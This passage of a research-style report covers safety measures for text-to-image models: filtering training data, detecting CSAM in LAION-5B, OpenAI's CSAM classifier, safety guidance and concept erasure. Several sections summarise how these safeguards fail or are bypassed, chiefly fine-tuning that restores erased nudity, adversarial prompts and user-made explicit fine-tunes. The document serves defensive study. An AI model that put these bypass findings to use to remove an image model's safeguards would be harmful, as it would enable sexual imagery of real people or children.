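Filtering can also make it harder to combine some lawful elements into an unlawful picture. In *Capable, Open, and Safe*, Black Forest Labs (2026) argues that removing nude and pornographic images helps prevent this. The claim is plausible when a filter can find one of the elements. A sexual picture of a real person combines a likeness with a naked body, and a model trained on few images of naked bodies will draw them badly. Filtering helps less when every element is too ordinary to remove. In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Koltermann (2026) summarizes an experiment in which removing pictures of children also gave limited protection.

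### Later training on harmless pictures

Developers usually train a generator further before releasing it, often on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues did the same with all seven models, using about 3,100 images that every judge considered safe, and all seven became less safe. The filtered model's rise of 8.7 points, to 25.3%, was the largest among the full-size models.

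The team points out that filtering still helped, because the model trained on the 9.6% set was 6.9 points worse after the extra training. But few developers would start with such a dirty set. The model trained on the original data rose to 26.6%, and its gap with the filtered model shrank from 4 points to 1.3. For a developer with data like the original set, one round of harmless training removed about two-thirds of the benefit of filtering.

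The safety-trained encoder, SafeCLIP, kept its advantage after a shorter round of extra training. The rate rose from 9.2% to 18.6% for the filtered model with SafeCLIP and from 15.8% to 24.5% for the one with the standard encoder, an increase of about 9 points in each case. The team suspects that the extra training makes pictures more realistic and closer to the prompt, and that this also makes unsafe requests more likely to succeed. That would explain why training on a set with nothing unsafe in it can have this effect.

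Safeguards that developers add after training can erode in the same way. Alam and colleagues took 11 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each altered by a different method to suppress unsafe pictures, and trained them further on ordinary captioned photographs. On a scale where higher scores mean the model kept more of its safety, the best method scored 0.98 and the worst 0.15. Image quality improved in all 11 cases, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed any loss of safety.

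*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) describes a similar result for FLUX, though the samples are small. Of 43 images that counted as safe after a safety edit to the model, 12 no longer did after further training.

### Newer models score as less safe

Friedrich and colleagues compared 17 open-weight models released since 2022 and found that the rate of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. If developers had become better at filtering, the rate should have fallen. Nudity stayed fairly flat, while self-harm increased.

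They offer several explanations that don't require safeguards to have weakened. Newer models follow prompts more closely and draw more realistically, so an adversarial prompt is more likely to produce the image it describes. Many companies filter out nudity but leave other categories mostly unfiltered, which would fit the different trends for nudity and self-harm. Some companies also concentrate on illegal material. Black Forest Labs, for example, focuses its pre-release tests on CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, so one of its models could do well by the company's standard and badly by LlavaGuard's. The team adds that many developers disclose too little for outsiders to know what they have done.

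A model's ability depends on more than its size. When the team tripled the size of its own generator to 3.6 billion weights, the version trained on filtered data produced unsafe pictures 16.3% of the time, almost the same rate as the smaller model. But both sizes had trained on the same data for the same number of steps, while newer commercial models differ from older ones in far more than size.

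Other comparisons support the link between a model's ability and its risk of producing harmful images. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a test of eight open models, found the highest risk among newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and HiDream, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 was among the lowest. Clean data can't explain that low score, because Stability AI trained the 1.x models on web images with little filtering.

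A model can also score well on safety tests because it fails to draw anything recognisable. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal models, which combine a language model and an image generator. The multimodal models produced more unsafe pictures. But on 50 crude prompts from the message board 4chan, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large returned damaged pictures (garbled shapes or nothing but lettering) 80% of the time and the Large Turbo version 66%, while none of the multimodal models exceeded 5%. Replacing the offensive words with harmless ones hardly changed the two rates, at 75.5% and 66.5%, so the models were not refusing anything. The automatic judge rated 99.4% of the damaged pictures as safe. On a set of prompts translated into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models received perfect safety scores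 because they could not interpret the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also found, with their harmless pairs, that some weaker models looked safer only because they left out one of the two things. A model's rate of unsafe images therefore means little unless the tester also reports how often the model drew what the prompt described.

### What people do with filtered models

Laboratory tests can also be a poor guide to actual misuse. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored as one of the safest models in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, yet *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 1.x family became a leading tool for making sexual images of real people. People train these models further on explicit pictures and share the results.

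Stability AI's changes in filtering policy make a rough natural experiment. The company barely filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.x, then filtered strictly for 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues think it included explicit images again for its next model, SDXL, though the company did not say. The researchers searched Civitai, a site where people share modified models and images made with them.

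| Model family | Results for explicit search terms | Modified models tagged NSFW | NSFW models per ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | over 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | over 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The first two columns exaggerate the effect of filtering, making it look almost complete, because hardly anyone used 2.x for anything. Judging by the ratios, people shared only about 900 ordinary models based on 2.x, compared with roughly 76,000 based on 1.x. By the fairer measure in the last column, sexual use fell by a little more than half.

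Even that drop may have other causes. Kamachee and colleagues mention changes in the models' design and in users' preferences, and quote a complaint that 2.0 was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. The 2.x family presumably includes version 2.1, which Stability AI trained further with a much looser filter. Few users returned, so the filter alone probably doesn't explain why they left. Still, the strict filter may have caused some of the initial unpopularity by removing so many pictures of people.

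Wan 2.x, a family of open-weight video generators from Alibaba, is a less encouraging case. Alibaba reported scoring all its training data for NSFW content and removing what was inappropriate. But Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan accounted for 40% of the search results for ten video models on sexual Reddit forums, compared with 16% on ordinary ones. Alibaba's report describes the filter in one sentence, and the company did not answer the researchers' questions, so it is impossible to tell whether the filter was weak or users got around it with further training. Civitai hosts thousands of add-ons that people have trained for video generators, many of them to produce sexual content. When the original data has been filtered, somebody has to do this extra training first, but once they share the result, others can use it without repeating the work.

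## Keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data

OpenAI built its filter for DALL-E 2 by having people label examples of sexual and violent images. A company could not lawfully build a filter for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) this way on its own, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. The law also restricts how developers test finished models. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that in the United States it is illegal to use CSAM, even simulated CSAM, to red-team a model, which means deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses.

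Developers therefore depend on a few organisations that handle this material as part of their work, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK. Even their staff try to look at the images as little as possible, because every viewing harms the child again and the work can damage investigators' mental health.

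### Known images and new ones

Hash matching is the oldest detection method. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that software computes from an image. An organisation such as NCMEC computes hashes of images that its staff have verified as abusive and shares the list. A developer can then compare hashes of its own images with the list without holding the originals.

A cryptographic hash identifies an exact copy of a file, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. A perceptual hash describes roughly what the picture looks like, so it still matches after someone resizes or compresses the image. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, is the dominant tool of this kind. A developer needs both the software and a list of hashes, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns that some services supply only one.

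Hash matching makes few mistakes, but it can only detect images that someone has already found, verified and added to a list. It therefore misses new abuse images, whether they are photographs or AI-generated.

*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Some developers train the classifier on confirmed CSAM, with help from an organisation that holds it. Others avoid using illegal material by combining a nudity detector with a program that estimates age, and flagging images that appear to show both nudity and a child. The combined method misses abuse in which the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. Errors in age estimation can also cause it to mistake a young-looking adult for a child.

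As of April 2026, fewer than five classifiers for new CSAM were on the market. Most platforms that disclosed using an outside classifier named Google's or the one from Thorn, a US non-profit that builds tools against child sexual abuse. Thorn offers its classifier for checking training datasets as well as prompts and finished images. According to François and colleagues, a safety engineer choosing between such products typically couldn't find out which of the two methods a maker had used or how often its classifier failed.

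### What Stanford found in LAION-5B

Until late 2023, nobody had measured how much CSAM was in a large public training set. People who worked with LAION-5B had reported seeing suspicious captions and pictures, but they could not lawfully search for more. David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found a way to search the dataset without looking at the pictures. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of instances of known CSAM, along with new candidates that outside organisations later verified.

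Thiel described the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team started with the entries most likely to be abusive, judging partly by LAION's NSFW scores. It sent their links to PhotoDNA, which fetched each image and compared it with known material, so the team never downloaded the images. Links that matched went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could look at the images and confirm or reject the matches. The team then used the numerical summaries that LAION had published with the dataset to find and check similar entries.

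The team looked for images that were not on any list by running Thorn's classifier in a temporary cloud environment and passing the highest-scoring links to the Canadian centre. It also compared the exact fingerprints in LAION's records with a list from NCMEC. Checking the whole dataset with PhotoDNA was impractical because the service accepted about five requests a second by default, and at that rate 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years.

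News reports give different totals because they count different things. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) gives the number of entries examined, while 404 Media separates suspected images from confirmed ones.

| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Links in LAION-5B | 5.85 billion |
| Entries Stanford examined | over 32 million |
| Suspected instances of CSAM | 3,226 |
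| Instances confirmed by outsiders | 1,008 |
| Links LAION removed in 2024 | 2,236 |

The Stanford team said its count was significantly too low. About 30% of the links it checked were already dead, and abusive images probably disappear from the web faster than others. A developer who downloaded the dataset in 2022 may therefore have trained on images that Stanford could no longer check. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

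Even so, suspected CSAM made up only about one in 1.8 million entries in the dataset, which makes a classifier hard to use on its own. A classifier that caught 90% of the suspected images and wrongly flagged only one harmless image in 10,000 would flag about 2,900 abusive images and 585,000 harmless ones, or roughly 200 harmless images for each abusive one. A developer can discard all of them unseen, but reporting them is harder because someone has to look at an image to confirm what it is.

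LAION said that it had developed "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content before releasing its datasets. Thiel told Hendrix that the filters relied on LAION's own image analysis and a list of keywords, some of them poorly chosen. Thiel thought LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation.

Most of the CSAM that Stanford researchers found had an NSFW score above 0.9. This is partly because the team began its search among high-scoring entries, so the result is weak evidence about abusive images with low scores. But it suggests that an ordinary filter for sexual content also removes much CSAM. Stability AI's strict cut-off for Stable Diffusion 2.0 would have excluded all of these high-scoring images, while the looser cut-off for version 2.1 would have let in any that scored below 0.98.

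### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took down LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M, in December 2023, "out of an abundance of caution", but everyone who had already downloaded them still had copies. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop people from sharing it, when no central authority hosts the images.

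Thiel had begun the project hoping to find and delete the entries that linked to abuse material. But the datasets were in public repositories that record every change, so deleting the entries would have left a public list of links to CSAM. He came to think that such datasets needed much larger changes, such as removing all explicit images or all images of children.

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian centre and Stanford, using lists of links and image hashes from these partners. LAION removed 2,236 links, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'*. LAION says only that the dataset is cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM, because a list of known material can't rule out images that none of the partners had seen.

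Changing the dataset did not change the models already trained on the original version. Thiel thought most of the harm came from the models rather than the dataset. He estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the generators trained on LAION-5B data, and his report recommended withdrawing those that had no added safety measures.

### Why removing the abusive images is not enough

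A thousand or even ten thousand abusive images are a tiny fraction of a training set of billions, so they may not explain why early versions of Stable Diffusion could produce CSAM. Thiel's broader explanation was that the developers had also included ordinary pictures of children and pictures of adult sexual activity, which a generator can combine even if its developer has removed every abusive image.

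Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a responsible-technology non-profit, take this into account in Safety by Design, their recommendations for AI developers. Besides removing CSAM, they advise developers to keep images of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the recommendations. In the training-data part of its pledge, OpenAI promises to source datasets responsibly, remove CSAM and other material that sexually exploits children, and report what it confirms, but that part doesn't mention keeping images of children separate from adult sexual content.

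A developer can follow the advice by removing either the adult sexual content or the pictures of children. The first option is closer to what OpenAI did for DALL-E 2 and what Black Forest Labs says it does. But "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define, as the disagreements between NSFW classifiers show. "A person under 18" is a clearer category, though age can be hard to judge from a picture.

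The most drastic option is to remove all images of people from the training data. OpenAI tried this with a version of GLIDE, and researchers could not get that model to draw any people. Few customers would want a generator with this limitation.

### An experiment with children wearing glasses

Removing only the images of children would be less drastic. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, December 2025) was the first study to test whether this works, and it describes the experiment that Koltermann summarized.

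The team first tested how well software can find children in a training set. It counted any depiction of a person under 18 as a child, including paintings and pictures that show only part of the body. It then compared more than 20 automated methods on two sets of captioned images. Some methods searched the captions for keywords, some estimated age from faces, and others used large models that can answer questions about a picture. Both the picture and the caption were useful. The best method found 94% of the children. In an earlier test, the better of two commercial systems had found 75.3%. But the best method needed a lot of computing power, and if 5% of a billion training images showed a child, it would still miss 3 million of them.

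The researchers then trained generators on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets, CC3M and LAION-Face. They could not lawfully or ethically test whether the models would produce CSAM, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Like CSAM, it combines two concepts that a model can learn separately. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child with glasses, how old the child looked, and whether the picture resembled a photograph.

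The team measured safety by the number of attempts a determined user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. A user needs five attempts for a more than 95% chance of success when r is 50%, and 29 when r is 10%. By this measure, a model is secure only if success would take an unreasonably long time. The team gives 20 years as an example of what a developer might aim for.

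The filtered models fell far short of that. A user needed at most 12 prompts to get an image of a child wearing glasses with high probability, about 10 more than with an unfiltered model. The filter did make the children look at least six years older than those from unfiltered models.

Further training removed most of the filter's limited protection. After the researchers trained a filtered model on some images of children, it needed about as many prompts as an unfiltered one, and the age difference shrank to two years. They also showed that further training can restore the ability to draw children even when the original filter was perfect. Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering out children gives no protection to open-weight models and only limited protection to models that users can't alter.

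The second conclusion applies to a model with no other safeguards. On a hosted service, each of those 12 prompts would have to pass the checks on requests and finished images, and the user could lose their account if even one failed. Needing ten extra attempts is therefore a bigger obstacle there. Editing tools are harder to safeguard because the user supplies the photograph, as the sexualised images of children made with Grok showed.

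It is also uncertain how well the results for glasses carry over to CSAM. The researchers filtered out children but left the glasses in, so they tested the effect of removing only one of the two concepts. If a developer also removed most sexual content, CSAM would presumably be harder to produce than images of children wearing glasses were in the experiment. But large commercial models combine concepts better than small experimental ones, which could make CSAM easier to produce.

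The filter also damaged the models in ways unrelated to abuse. Pictures of children also contain toys, parents and playgrounds, so removing those pictures leaves the model with fewer examples of these things. The filtered models had more trouble producing playgrounds. When asked for a mother, unfiltered models often drew a woman with a baby. The filtered models left out the baby, as intended, but they also drew noticeably older women. The detectors may have discarded some pictures of young women by mistake, or removing pictures of small children may have removed many young women because the children's mothers tend to be young.

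### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

Better detection of CSAM would help with every part of this problem. OpenAI released a classifier for new images in November 2026. NCMEC solved the problem of obtaining lawful examples for it by giving the company restricted access to data from past cases. The classifier also separately indicates whether an abusive image may be AI-generated, which OpenAI says is a first for a widely available classifier.

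OpenAI measured the 48% drop in flagged images by comparing the new classifier with its existing tool on pictures that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds results from three companies that tried the classifier early. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This figure measures precision and doesn't show how much the classifier missed. SafetyKit reported that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one kind of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that depends as much on the company's rules as on the classifier.

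OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, describing its training, performance and weaknesses. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, has built the classifier into its review tool, so it has some interest in the project's success.

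The most troubling result in the card is a racial gap in detection. According to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, the main detection signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. If the test images are typical, the signal is two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abusive image of a Black child as one of a child from another group. The tags follow US racial categories, which are only a rough guide to how people look, so the cause of the gap is harder to identify.

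Other companies may have the same problem or a worse one, but outsiders can't tell because those companies publish no comparable figures. Rodriguez and colleagues give OpenAI credit for disclosing the gap and say the company should now be expected to investigate and reduce it.

The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video. According to the card, precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, where CSAM is much rarer. The difference would be even greater in a web-scale training set, where abusive images may be as rare as they were in LAION-5B.

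OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it approves. These organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. OpenAI also tells developers never to submit material they already know is CSAM.

### Who may test a model

The maker of a classifier can at least test it on real cases held by NCMEC. François and colleagues propose making such tests routine. An organisation such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation would keep a secure set of verified images. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive the error rates, broken down by the type of image and the children's characteristics, without having access to the images.

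Testing an image generator is legally harder because a successful attack creates a new illegal picture. OpenAI says the US prohibition makes it harder to test its safeguards thoroughly. The company has supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, that would legally protect responsible work on detecting and preventing AI-generated abuse material.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can produce CSAM. Authorised testers could measure this ability directly instead of estimating it from pictures of children in glasses, as Creţu and colleagues had to.

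## Changing the model so that it avoids sexual and violent images

Even a model trained on carefully filtered data can produce sexual and violent pictures. A developer can make this rarer by steering the model as it generates an image, training it further, or changing the text encoder. Several of these methods build on guidance, the technique that generators use to follow prompts closely.

### How guidance works

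During training, the developer leaves out the caption for a random share of the pictures. The model therefore learns to estimate the noise in a picture both with and without a prompt. When somebody requests an image, the model makes both estimates at every step, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

guided estimate = e(z) + s × [e(z, p) − e(z)]

Here z is the noisy picture and p is the prompt. The model's estimate of the noise is e(z) without the prompt and e(z, p) with it. The guidance scale, s, sets how strongly the prompt affects the result. Suppose the model's estimate at one point in the picture is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At a scale of 7.5, a common choice for Stable Diffusion, the software uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 estimate a direction instead of the noise, but the formula is the same.

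*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) presented this as a replacement for classifier guidance, an older technique that needed a separately trained image classifier to steer image generation. Both techniques can also steer a picture away from something.

### Steering away from unwanted content

Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third estimate, e(z, u), where u is a written description of what the picture should avoid. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, used a list of 20 terms for u, including violence, blood, nudity and cruelty. The formula becomes:

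guided estimate = e(z) + s × [e(z, p) − e(z) − γ], with γ = μ × [e(z, u) − e(z)]

The new term, γ, pushes the estimate away from the unwanted content. In the example, if the unwanted description also gives an estimate of 0.3 and μ is 1, then γ is 0.1. This cancels the pull of the prompt at that point, so the guided estimate falls from 0.95 to 0.2.

The software sets μ separately for each part of the picture. μ is zero wherever e(z, p) exceeds e(z, u) by at least a chosen cut-off, which is meant to leave alone the parts that the prompt is not pulling towards the unwanted content. The software can also wait several steps before steering the picture away from that content, so that the overall composition forms first.

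The team tested four strengths on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 4,703 prompts that people had written for image generators and that were likely to produce inappropriate images. The table shows the percentage of images that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate.

| Strength | Steps before the push begins | Sexual prompts | Violence prompts | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% | 43% | 39% |
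| Weak | 15 | 23% | 36% | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 14% | 23% | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 9% | 17% | 13% |
| Maximum | 0 | 6% | 14% | 9% |

The rates in the bottom row are about the same as the classifiers' false-positive rate, so few of those pictures may really have been inappropriate. The strong setting cut the rate by about three-quarters for sexual prompts and three-fifths for violent ones. The weak setting could remove blood splatters but not severe injuries. In nude images, the medium setting tended to add a bikini, and the stronger ones added more clothing, such as a dress.

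The method also reduced nudity that prompts did not clearly ask for. Given the prompt "Japanese body", Stable Diffusion drew explicit nudity more than 75% of the time, compared with an average of 35% for equivalent prompts covering 50 countries. The strong setting cut these figures to 12% and about 9%.

Safety guidance also changed harmless pictures. FID, an image-quality score on which lower is better, rose from 14.4 without guidance to 18.8 at the maximum setting. But in a user study, people rated the pictures made with guidance as equal to or better than the originals about 63% of the time.

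Safety guidance works only if the model has learned what the unwanted content looks like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such material from the training data, although most developers try to do this. But when they added safety guidance to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on strictly filtered data, the combination reduced nudity further than safety guidance did on the unfiltered model. The two approaches can apparently work together, at least when the filter is imperfect.

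*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also proposes changing only part of a picture instead of using a filter to block the whole image. The system compares the prompt with sets of harmful and harmless concepts, finds the region of the picture most closely tied to any harmful match, and suppresses only that region. The user gets an altered picture instead of a refusal, so an attacker learns less about where the filter's limits are.

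### OpenAI's use of a classifier in DALL-E 3

OpenAI used the older technique, classifier guidance, as a safeguard in its commercial image generator DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that early versions occasionally produced suggestive pictures in response to innocent prompts, such as one about a person enjoying a picnic in a park. The problem was most noticeable in pictures of women.

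When the classifier that checks finished images flagged one as "racy", the system sent the same prompt back to the generator with a special marker. The generator then drew the picture again using classifier guidance, in which the software calculates at each step which small change to the unfinished picture would lower the classifier's score, and makes that change. Someone who asked for a picnic could therefore still get a picture of one, and the system drew only flagged pictures twice.

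The rate of unrequested suggestive images fell to 0.7% in the version that OpenAI launched, measured on prompts chosen to provoke such images. OpenAI did not publish the earlier rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also used automatic classifiers to judge the test images. If these included the classifier that guided image generation, the 0.7% would leave out whatever that classifier tends to miss.

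### Retraining the model to avoid a concept

Steering works only while the steering software is running, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that software. Concept erasure instead changes the model's weights to produce the same effect. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which many later methods have reused.

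The developer makes two copies of the finished model, freezes one and trains the other. The copy in training learns to match this target whenever the prompt is the unwanted concept, c:

e_new(z, c) → e_old(z) − η × [e_old(z, c) − e_old(z)]

Here e_new is the estimate from the copy in training, e_old is the estimate from the frozen copy, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Guidance exaggerates the difference in brackets, whereas this formula subtracts it. With the earlier numbers and η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the estimate without a prompt stays at 0.2, ordinary guidance then gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, so asking for the concept pushes the picture away from it.

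The developer doesn't need to collect pictures, because the training uses half-finished ones that the model itself generates from a word such as "nudity". ESD took 1,000 rounds of adjustment, each using one picture. By comparison, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, according to Gandikota and colleagues.

The developer also has to choose which weights to train. Some layers of the model respond directly to the words in the prompt, and changing only those is enough to stop it from imitating a named artist. Nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the team changed the other layers to prevent it.

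On the same 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts. Version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417, and the erased model produced 134. A short round of extra training thus removed more nudity than training a new model on filtered data, though the two models also differed in other ways.

Stronger erasure did more damage to unrelated pictures. The team prompted the modified models for ten kinds of ordinary object, such as a petrol pump or a golf ball, and measured how often an image classifier recognised the objects in the resulting pictures.

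| Strength (η) | Nudity removed | Drop in recognition of ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

General measures of image quality can miss this kind of damage. At the lowest strength, the erased model scored slightly better than the original on FID, one such measure. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also found that erasure methods worsened pictures of concepts they weren't meant to erase.

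Broad concepts are harder to erase completely. When the team tried to erase churches, the classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the pictures, down from 74% before the change. The model had mostly stopped drawing the crosses. Similarly, a model changed to erase violence might leave out the blood but still draw the stabbing.

### Changing the text encoder

A developer can also leave the image-making part unchanged and retrain the text encoder, so that an unsafe request produces numbers close to those for a safe one. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) takes this approach. It started with ordinary captioned photographs and used a language model and an image generator to make an unsafe counterpart of each caption and picture. The resulting collection has about 169,000 sets, each containing a safe caption and picture and their unsafe counterparts.

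Part of the training rewards the new encoder for placing each unsafe caption near its safe partner:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ cos(T(unsafe caption), T₀(safe caption))

T is the encoder in training, T₀ is a frozen copy of the original, and N is the number of pairs. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so a lower loss means a closer match. Other parts of the training link captions to pictures and keep the encodings of safe captions near their original positions.

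Some of the pairs match badly. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a gun on a table next to a child, which was paired with a safe caption about a cake next to some fruit. Training on this pair teaches the encoder to ignore the child as well as the gun. The paper's successor to Safe-CLIP pairs each unsafe caption with the safe caption closest in meaning from the whole collection, which here describes a child at a table with some food. Training also starts with the easier pairs and adds harder ones later.

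In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the two encoders reduced the average rate of unsafe pictures about equally, from 37.1% to 16.1% with Safe-CLIP and 16.0% with SafeR-CLIP. SafeR-CLIP, the newer encoder, kept more of the original CLIP's general ability but still lost some. On average across 11 standard tests, the original CLIP correctly classified 74.3% of pictures, compared with 60.2% for SafeR-CLIP and 52.2% for Safe-CLIP. These tests measure how well an encoder matches pictures with labels, and a generator that uses the encoder may not get worse by the same amount.

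Combining a safer encoder with weak safety guidance cut the unsafe rate from 23.7% to 13.9%, but with strong guidance the rate fell only from 12.1% to 12.0%. Safer encoders also reduce unsafe output from models trained on filtered data, by about 5 percentage points in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues.

### Training on a classifier's scores

Developers often use preference training to make a finished generator more likely to draw the kinds of picture that people, or a program standing in for them, rate highly. A safety classifier can also provide the ratings. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) trained a generator with feedback from an NSFW classifier. "Differentiable" means that software can calculate how a small change to the generator's weights would change the score, then adjust the weights to improve it.

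Before this training, the prompt "swimsuit" mostly produced pictures of people wearing swimsuits, but afterwards it produced pictures of swimsuits laid out flat. This works well for ambiguous requests because the user still gets a swimsuit, though it may not suit a clothing company that wants a picture of a person wearing one.

### Faster versions of a model

Many people use generators that need only one to four steps to make a picture, compared with 28 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 50 for FLUX.1 [dev] at their usual settings. Developers make these fast versions by training a "student" model to reproduce the results of a slower "teacher". Ziv and Sharif found that this training makes models less safe and harder to fix. They gave each model 1,000 explicit prompts, and the table shows the percentage of pictures in which a detector found explicit nudity. The researchers made the fast FLUX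 model themselves.

| Erasure method | SD 3.5 Large (teacher) | SD 3.5 Turbo (student) | FLUX.1 [dev] (teacher) | Fast FLUX (student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |
| DICE | – | 3.2% | – | 5.3% |

UCE calculates its changes to the model's weights directly, without further training. EraseAnything is a recent method designed for models like FLUX, but it had almost no effect on SD 3.5 Turbo. The researchers saw similar trends when they tried to erase violence.

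They think guidance is part of the explanation. A fast model learns to imitate a teacher whose estimates already include guidance, so the exaggeration becomes part of its weights. The difference between its estimates with and without the word "nudity" is then a poor indicator of what to avoid. In SD 3.5 Turbo, the cosine similarity between this difference and the teacher's was only 0.30. In the fast FLUX model, which had a gentler kind of training, it was 0.64, and erasure worked better.

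Ziv and Sharif designed DICE for fast models. It spreads training evenly across all noise levels, because fast models are most easily disturbed when the picture is nearly all noise. It also penalises the model for drifting from its original estimates. On SD 3.5 Turbo, a score that predicts how much people will like harmless pictures fell by about 1.5% with four steps and 5% with one step.

How safe a model seems after DICE depends on which detector checks its pictures. A second detector flagged 66.5% of SD 3.5 Turbo's pictures before DICE and 43.1% afterwards. Even by the first detector, 12.3% of prompts produced at least one nude picture in five attempts. Adversarial prompts succeeded between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the model and the type of attack.

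### Whether the suppression lasts

Later work has shown that users who have a model's weights can circumvent erasure, contrary to what Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023. For *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further, with and without ESD, on three sets of cartoon pictures. They then gave the models one set of harsh prompts and measured how many of the resulting pictures a detector flagged for exposed body parts.

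| Further training on | Original model | Model with nudity erased |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 24% |
| Pokémon | 64% | 34% |
| Naruto | 66% | 40% |
| Danbooru (anime pictures) | 77% | 71% |

After training on Danbooru, the erased model was almost as likely to produce nudity as the original. The Danbooru pictures may be partly responsible, because training on them also made the original model produce more nudity on safe prompts. But that doesn't explain the effect of the Pokémon pictures, which made the original model produce less nudity and the erased one more.

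This agrees with the tests by Alam and colleagues, in which ordinary photographs weakened many of the safeguards that developers had added after training. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about ESD and UCE. A little further training brought erased objects back in convincing detail. This suggests that the methods had blocked the usual route to a concept but left most of the model's ability to draw it intact.

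A developer can try to make the change more durable. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, small units in a generator that help determine which parts of the picture and prompt affect one another. Some heads hardly change when people train a model on new subjects. After an erased model was trained further, these stable heads produced outputs closer to the original model's than other heads did. The paper's method, SHACE, therefore leaves the stable heads' weights unchanged and applies the erasure to the rest of the model.

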